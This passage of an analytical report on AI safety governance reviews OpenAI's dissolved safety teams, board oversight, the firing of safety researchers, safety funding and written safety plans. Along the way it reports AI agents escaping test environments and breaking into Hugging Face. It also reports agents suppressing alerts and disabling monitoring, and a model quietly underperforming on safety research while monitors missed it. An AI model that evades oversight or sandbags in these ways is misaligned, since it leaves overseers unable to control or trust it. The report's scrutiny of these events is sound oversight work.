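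The suit goes against California's financial interests. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it for OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. But Bonta, as an elected official, may gain from a prominent case even if the state does not.

### Learning from failures people survive

The summer's events support Christiano on one important point, since both companies ran experiments based on the break-ins. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations modeled partly on the real incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's ordinary models did not misbehave as much. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems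 in 56% of the trials, and Astra did so in none. These are the companies' own results, but results of this kind are hard to reconcile with item 37.

However, people knew about the danger before July. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that their work there had covered the risk of models cheating their way through a company's infrastructure. Herbert-Voss left to start a company partly because this risk was so difficult to defend against. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than asked. OpenAI had experienced staff and had been warned, but it changed its practices only after a public failure with an outside victim.

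The failure was also unusually easy to learn from. Christiano worried that companies can sell valuable products without solving alignment, but these agents had disrupted OpenAI's own research systems and taken control of part of them, which gave the company a strong reason to fix the problem. The agents had also left written traces of their reasoning. OpenAI later found that if its monitoring of such reasoning had been running on these tests, it would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI has since made this monitoring compulsory, but the British institute's December findings suggest that it is becoming less reliable. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

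## Safety teams dissolved and researchers lost at OpenAI

Some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times first reported this account, and twenty Democratic members of Congress repeated it in a letter to the company in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

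OpenAI set up several teams and a board committee to give such warnings more influence, but it has since dissolved at least three of the teams. Their history is relevant to Yudkowsky's item 42, that nobody has a plan, and item 43, that the people in charge leave it to critics to look for flaws.

### A plan with a deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work on superalignment, its term for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they admitted that the company had no way to control such a system. Existing methods relied on human supervision, and people would not be able to supervise a system far more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

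They wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. They would proceed in three steps:

1. Train the system on tasks too difficult for people to judge, with other AI models helping to judge them.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that the team's methods catch the worst cases.

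Whatever one thinks of the method, this was a written, public plan with a deadline and a budget, which is more than one would expect from item 42.

The budget was less generous than it sounded. It was 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. Divided evenly, it would have come to 5% of the 2023 total each year, and a smaller share of the company's computing power as it bought more chips. OpenAI also committed the computing power to work on the problem rather than to the team, and expected other teams to contribute to that work.

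Even on a modest reading of the promise, the team got much less computing power than it expected. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never came close to 20%. They said that nobody told the team how the company would calculate the figure, that it got a share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

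The team's best-known result was a December 2023 paper on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, as people would one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples for GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, but not as well as it could have with correct labels. The paper was a respectable start on the first step of the team's plan. According to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of computing power held back more ambitious ideas.

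### The board's attempt to remove Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later opened a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Formally, the directors could overrule any commercial plan.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been open with it. Sutskever, a director, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, negotiated Altman's return amid fears that the company could split, according to Fortune (2024). Altman was back within days. Sutskever apologised, and he and several others who had voted for the dismissal left the board. Altman regained his board seat the following March, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI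 Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

The board had not cited a safety problem, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would have judged a dangerous model. The board also explained its decision badly, and a better-prepared one might have kept more of the staff on its side. But the episode did test whether the directors could use their main power against the wishes of employees and investors, and they could not. The directors controlled a legal entity, but the researchers could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Krakovna had described the same obstacle at DeepMind.

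Money probably mattered too, because many employees owned equity. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Few people would let a board risk even a small fraction of that without a very good explanation.

Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, so the Superalignment team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's computing shortages got worse after the crisis. Another said the shortages had existed from the beginning, which would mean they resulted from the company's priorities rather than revenge.

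### May 2024

Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team, ten months into its four-year plan, and reassigning them.

The two leaders gave different accounts of their departures. Sutskever seemed to suggest that he was not leaving over safety, and a month later he founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, as quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They wanted to rely on rigorous testing of models under development and have safety work keep pace with each new model.

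Their approach resembles Christiano's view that researchers can learn from experiments before the critical try, so it isn't merely an excuse. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the computing power and then withheld it.

Outsiders might have learned much less of this if OpenAI's exit agreements had stayed in force. Employees who left had to promise not to criticise the company and not to reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused or broke the promise could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity.

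The news site Vox revealed the terms that May. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Before the end of the month, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism. This failure was clearly correctable, since OpenAI gave up a useful means of keeping people quiet within weeks of one news report, with no court or regulator involved.

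On 4 June, thirteen people published an open letter titled "Right to Warn". Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind or still did, according to VentureBeat. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts
- a culture in which staff may criticise the company openly
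- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The fourth principle is demanding for any company, since the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. California later enacted a narrower version of what the signatories wanted in SB 53, which protects staff who report serious dangers.

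### Who can stop a release

On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike resigned, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) listed Altman as one of the committee's four leaders, so he would have been reviewing his own decisions as chief executive. He left the committee that September, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*.

OpenAI then planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* described. In May, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October, the attorneys general let the business become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission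 in its charter.

In return OpenAI made 20 concessions, which a coalition of critics listed and checked in Not For Private Gain (2026). In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits. The nonprofit appoints and can remove those directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can demand safeguards or halt a release.

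The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested the delay of a model twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that a body inside OpenAI can overrule the release schedule, because he was under oath and the delays must have hurt the company in some way. But it is not public which models he meant, what was wrong with them or how long they were delayed, which could have been three days or three months.

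The critics also found weaknesses. The committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own. Nobody has said publicly whether it knew about the escapes from test environments that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board in the summer of 2026, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly overseeing themselves. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

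OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In September it chose Paul Christiano, an early critic of Yudkowsky who had been working for the federal testing centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The choice was not designed to please investors. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), Christiano has warned of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future and said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

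Putting Christiano on this committee is a step in the right direction by the standard of item 43. No one has tested whether he and Kolter could stop a model that the staff badly wanted to release, and they have less formal power than the 2023 board had.

### Three more teams

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety work after 2024. The table includes a fourth team, Preparedness, whose end the company denies.

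| Team | Its job | When it ended | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | May 2024 | Safety work should stay close to models under development |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | It moved the staff to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promote the mission among staff and the public | Early 2026 | A routine reorganisation |
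| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from models | End of July 2026, according to the Financial Times | It did not disband the team |

The AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) covered his exit. He wrote that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He said he wanted more freedom to publish, and he did not accuse the company of pushing him out.

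The Mission Alignment team matters less than its name suggests. Its job was mainly to explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, Data Phoenix reported, although it was also supposed to check that the company's conduct matched the mission. Altman announced the team in September 2024, and it had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned them, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company in July 2026, saying that he had no particular reason and could also work for safe AGI outside a leading laboratory.

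The changes of July 2026 were more important. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already ran part of the research. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier influence on decisions about models and launches.

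In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior people in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but not the new division of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives arguments for and against the change. Specialists who work beside the engineers may see problems sooner, and executives can easily ignore the warnings of a separate team. But when one team is responsible for the whole assessment, everyone knows whom to ask if it goes wrong.

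In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described what tends to happen to such teams at large technology companies. Executives lose interest, commercial pressure grows, and some staff protest publicly. The company then breaks up the team and says that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Chen's reasons fit this pattern, but a sincere manager might also write them. The reorganisation did not prevent OpenAI from slowing down Astra in August over its hacking ability.

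### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that also investigated it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

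The dispute began over the written reasoning that current models produce while they work. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper arguing that developers should preserve this reasoning because it lets people see what a model is planning. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer without writing their reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel and by August had written a similar proposal with colleagues. He said he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after getting permission to discuss the subject with him.

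On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that security staff then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff said they suspected the leak had gone through Greenblatt, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later managers called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

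Each of the three reported being given a different reason. Managers told Korbak that he had communicated with an outside party through unapproved channels. Balesni said they accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She answered that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She also said that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

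OpenAI published its fullest account on 9 October, in a note from its research leaders reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that Wang's access to the email was not in itself the problem.

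The researchers had published a four-page letter to the board and the safety committees the day before. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with these requests. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

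OpenAI has not made the most important facts public: what information the three mishandled, who received it and which rules they broke. The three say it never explained this to them in writing either. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the October letter, asked for these details by 13 November, but no public answer has turned up.

OpenAI's position is not absurd, because a company investigating a leak has reason to worry when employees' messages to the suspected recipient have vanished. Its security staff were also already on edge. Some weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI had also tolerated much criticism from the three. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that it allowed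 him to say so.

On the other hand, Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he described disappearing messages as ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thought the stated reasons were weak and probably pretexts, partly because they differed so much for people dismissed at the same time. A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless document with outside researchers, and that the company was punishing him for taking security concerns to the board.

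Outsiders can't determine the motive from this evidence. The effect on other employees is clearer, although the account comes from Korbak, who said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, the dismissals made OpenAI's managers less likely to hear about the next problem, whatever the three had done.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent assessors, but it has not. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and will publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms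 it or Apollo can establish it independently.

This is narrower than what Altman promised in September, when he said independent assessors would have access similar to an employee's. In early December Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating part of the training of a single model as the full scope of the work. Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with its transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that neither man had publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

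### Famous exits and ordinary turnover

Newspapers report when a worried safety researcher resigns but seldom when a new one is hired, so a list of departures can make a stable team look as if it is collapsing. People have been leaving every part of OpenAI's business. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) covers ten senior departures or reduced roles in 2026, seven of them in products, operations, marketing or sales. Two of the ten were executives who stepped back because of illness, not because of the company's conduct.

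Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders, estimated in August of that year that about half of its roughly 30 AGI safety researchers had left within months. That is far more than ordinary turnover, but it is one critic's estimate of a small group in a bad year. No comparable count exists for 2026, when OpenAI employed many more people, so there is no way to tell whether its safety staff has grown or shrunk as a share of the company.

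Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also resigned publicly, in September 2026. He warned in a widely read statement that some of the people who build AI see a real possibility that it will cause human extinction. According to Hindustan Times, he was alarmed by METR's report on OpenAI's agents rather than by a dispute over his own team. Anthropic has also gained researchers from OpenAI. Leike moved there in May 2024 to continue much the same research, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024). Andrea Vallone, who had studied how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, joined his team after leaving OpenAI in late 2025. OpenAI, in turn, hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness.

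Google's best-known case is older and concerned AI ethics rather than catastrophic risk. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethics team, lost her job after a dispute over a research paper. At xAI the co-founder Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that supports safety research, but he did not publicly accuse the company of neglecting safety. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has had a public series of dissolved teams and protesting researchers like OpenAI's. That doesn't make them safer, because a company will have few resignations in protest if it has few safety researchers or if its researchers expect nothing from it on safety. The *AI Safety Index* ranked xAI far below OpenAI.

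### What moved and what stayed

One reading is that safety staff lose whenever they get in the way of products and speed. The withheld computing power, the failure of the 2023 board and the executives' answer to the warnings about monitoring all support this reading. But these events all happened at one company under one chief executive, so they are much weaker evidence about the industry than the same number of events at different companies would be. The two delays Kolter described in his testimony count against the claim that safety staff always lose.

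On a more hopeful reading, the field lost little, because people took their knowledge elsewhere. Leike continued his research at Anthropic. According to 莊's *OpenAI再失一名元老*, Brundage and Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, founded a nonprofit that presses laboratories to maintain high safety standards. Jade Leung went from OpenAI's governance team to the British institute, and Christiano has now returned to OpenAI and sits on the committee that can halt a release. Public pressure also ended the exit agreements and contributed to legal protection for whistleblowers. Wiblin argues that such pressure works because companies fear losing the staff they need.

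Both readings can be true. Researchers who resign can easily take their expertise to another employer, but they lose any authority they had over OpenAI's models. Leike can do excellent work at Anthropic and still have no say in when OpenAI trains its next model. The new protections are also limited. They help someone who reports a serious danger to the authorities, but Korbak says he lost his job over how he talked to an outside auditor the company had invited, and it is unclear whether any law covers that.

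OpenAI's employees could promote safety by threatening to leave. In 2023, they used that threat to force the board to reinstate their chief executive within days. They have never made such a threat over the dissolution of a safety team, a broken promise of computing power or a dismissed colleague.

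## Plans, money and people in safety research

A researcher who leaves OpenAI over safety has many more places to work than in 2022. The field has grown severalfold since Yudkowsky wrote items 38 to 43 of *AGI Ruin*, and several groups have published plans for surviving advanced AI. He did not expect growth to help. In item 38 he argues that the field cannot recognise real progress, so even a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. One donor expects to commit that much in 2026, which would test Yudkowsky's prediction.

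### People

*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, by Benjamin Hilton of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, is the most careful estimate for 2022. It puts the number working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe at around 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical research. Hilton averaged three methods. For technical researchers alone, staff lists in a database of safety organisations gave 196, an older estimate that includes a share of academic computer science gave 580, and Stephen McAleese's list of organisations gave 267.

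By 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 of them in technical research and the rest in areas such as policy and advocacy. That count is based on the staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications of 119 organisations. It is probably too low, since it leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time. The technical workforce had roughly doubled in three years, and the non-technical workforce had grown about fivefold. By comparison, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

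Estimates for 2026 are vaguer. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, but not tens of thousands. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Both could be right if most of the field works outside those companies. Training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, so any count of established staff will soon be out of date. Nobody knows whether these programmes teach people to notice lethal difficulties unprompted, the ability Yudkowsky cares about in items 39 and 41.

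### Money

According to the 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, about $50 million went into reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while billions went into making AI more capable. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, gave $46 million in 2023, and the second largest, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave about $30 million. He estimated that companies spent $32 million a year on their own safety teams, by multiplying staff by salaries and doubling the result for overheads. A reasonable guess for the 2023 total is therefore about $100 million.

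The current figures are far higher. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Emily Oehlsen, president of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion in 2026 for technical safety, security and building up the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), kept by the crowdfunding platform Manifund, lists thirteen funders, whose figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. That sum counts some money twice, because donors give through one another, and includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

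Investment in the companies has also grown. By January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had together raised a little over $18 billion. In 2026 they attracted about $183 billion in venture capital, roughly a hundred times what donors expected to give to safety. Some of that money pays for safety work inside the companies, but the imbalance is not obviously smaller than it was in 2020.

Governments contribute much less than private donors. Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for outside researchers (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, told the technology news site DIGIT that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough". By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's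 cloud business also backed the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

The government promised a second round that summer. But by August the institute's page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Irving now leads Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient has given it $160 million, several times the whole British fund. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

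### Who judges the work

Coefficient is short of people who can decide what to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, said that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Yudkowsky claims in item 40 that funders cannot tell good work from bad without his help, so how these people decide matters a great deal.

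A commenter who has judged grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found the shortage puzzling, because that fund hires part-time judges who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. The post's writer replied that some good organisations were waiting in a queue, others fell below Coefficient's standard, and most of the new staff would design organisations that did not yet exist and find founders for them. The writer also cited a decade of watching what earlier grants achieved, but gave no examples. Another commenter gave one, Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI, which "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

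Some recent grants resemble the payments to proven geniuses that Yudkowsky warns against in item 40. In 2026 Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs reliably, which should help wherever researchers can state a safety problem precisely. Yudkowsky worries that they won't know which problems matter, and they can't learn that from a proof.

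Donors have also tried prizes for finished work, in which Yudkowsky had slightly more hope. A small fund for research on corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown, has paid out $75,000 in such prizes. Yudkowsky is now one of fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new funding scheme that expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. This gives him a part in funding decisions, which he had previously only criticized, but it doesn't show whether the other fourteen evaluators choose well.

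### What would count as progress

Item 38 could still be true of a field with more money and people. If researchers pick problems on which they can appear to succeed, a field ten times larger will publish ten times as many papers without making anyone safer. Better evidence of progress would be a result that persuades people who had no reason to want it to be true, or leads a company to do something it would rather not.

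Tests would help most if researchers who disagree with each other agreed beforehand on what would count as success. Astra did far better than the older model in the test that OpenAI built after the summer break-ins, but OpenAI had trained both models and ran the test itself. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

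Other groups often lack the means to repeat such experiments. Many of the most worrying behaviours do not appear in small models, and the leading companies publish some of their findings late or not at all. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to check a result, or may spend months rediscovering something a company already knows. Money for computing power helps them check results only if the company also grants access to the model.

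Some safety research has changed how companies train models. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model how to respond. McAleese lists it among OpenAI's contributions to safety. It also made chatbots much better products, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it whether or not it made advanced AI safer.

Monitoring models' written reasoning is stronger evidence against item 38, because researchers argued for it before the break-ins showed that it was useful. It would have caught the break-ins early, and OpenAI has since made it compulsory at considerable expense. However, it detects trouble only in models that still reveal their plans.

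Joint work by rivals is useful because each has a reason to look for mistakes in the others' claims. On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high score instead of learning to do each task.

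An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, made a similar prediction using a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is, the more variety it needs, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log graph. Companies can test this by training similar models on narrower and wider sets of tasks. A failed prediction would be almost as valuable as a successful one, because it would show that researchers can discover they are wrong.

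Item 38 therefore looks too strong as Yudkowsky wrote it. Researchers can recognise at least some progress on failures that show up in present models. But he was writing about progress on systems capable enough to hide their failures, and researchers have no comparable way to tell whether a method would work on those.

### The plan of 2024

Yudkowsky's claim in item 42 that there is no written plan is easier to check. *Have we already lost?*, a three-part LessWrong essay from April 2026, sets out the plan that many safety researchers were following in 2024 and compares it with what happened. The writer helped draft METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, so the essay is partly a review of their own work.

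| Step | What it relied on | How it looked in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy time through promises to pause if tests found danger | Enough political will to make the promises hold | Other companies' policies were mostly looser than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had loosened its own |
| Use early AI systems as safety researchers | Rough control methods that work on models able to make researchers two or three times as productive | The methods had lasted longer than some people expected |
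| Turn the AI's work into technical and policy solutions | Problems that people can state clearly enough for an AI to work on | People had put the least effort into this step |

The plan's supporters had a fallback for the first step, though they liked it less. A careful company could get many months ahead and use that lead to work on safety. The writer thinks this became more plausible as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. But it depends on Anthropic using its lead this way, which is less certain now that the company has withdrawn its general promise to pause.

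The second part of the essay, *Have we already lost?*, is gloomier. It says that AI was advancing so fast that coding might be almost fully automated by 2028, and that the American government had turned against AI safety. It also says that ambitious research programmes, including attempts to reverse-engineer how trained networks work, had not produced major results. That admission counts a little against item 38, since researchers who could not recognise progress would not have noticed the lack of it.

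The writer nevertheless concluded that the community had not lost. The main technical reason, given in the third part of *Have we already lost?*, was that models were bad at acting covertly and had not deliberately sabotaged their developers' work. This was less reassuring by the autumn, after agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research systems and learned to suppress alerts. In April, one commenter had already questioned whether it was good news. The commenter argued that if models had begun to scheme while still weak, Anthropic could have published the evidence, which would have been a better argument for slowing down than any it had offered so far.

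Other readers disputed whose plan it was. One called it "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and said others in the field had worked to keep different plans alive. Another objected to the essay's idea of losing, since people outside the community might still steer events. Critics objected most to the writer's claim that the field no longer existed independently of Anthropic. They pointed to the many other organisations, especially in policy, but one conceded the claim was plausible for technical work, which is hard to do without access to the strongest models.

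The second step has since run into a new difficulty. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. Astra did not say that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, so anyone who hands safety research to an AI also needs a way to detect underperformance that the AI doesn't disclose.

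### Other written plans

Google DeepMind's plan is more technical. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that developers will keep building AI with roughly today's methods and that its abilities will grow without large sudden jumps. This would let researchers learn from each generation of models before the next arrives. They propose first trying to train a model to be aligned, using AI to help people judge its work. In case that fails, they would also monitor the model and restrict its access as though it were untrustworthy.

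The plan therefore accounts for the possibility that alignment training fails. It offers much less protection against the danger Yudkowsky emphasises, a sudden jump in abilities, because the lessons from weaker models might no longer apply. The decline in monitoring that the British institute reports also weakens the second line of defence. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a different criticism, telling TechCrunch that AGI is too poorly defined for anyone to evaluate such claims scientifically.

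The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The plan works only if both governments act decisively. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's writers, as saying that it is still right to recommend what would be good to an audience that probably won't listen. The loudest critics reply that superintelligence is not near enough to justify the plan's drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a more modest use for the plan as a minimum standard, under which a politician who proposes something else should be able to say where it leads and why the result would be at least as good.

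Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* takes the point of view of an imagined developer called Magma. Its plan ends when AI replaces human researchers, the world agrees on a long pause, or Magma destroys itself as a company, because Magma's staff might have much less influence after any of these outcomes.

Taken literally, item 42 is out of date. People have written plans, published them and looked for flaws in them, which is also part of what Yudkowsky asks for in item 43. But he would expect a real plan to change what powerful people do. OpenAI abandoned its Superalignment plan after ten months, and Anthropic does not treat the goals in its Roadmap as hard commitments. The AI Futures Project proposes restraining developers far more than either company proposed to restrain itself, but it has no authority over them.

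## International summits and proposals for a joint slowdown

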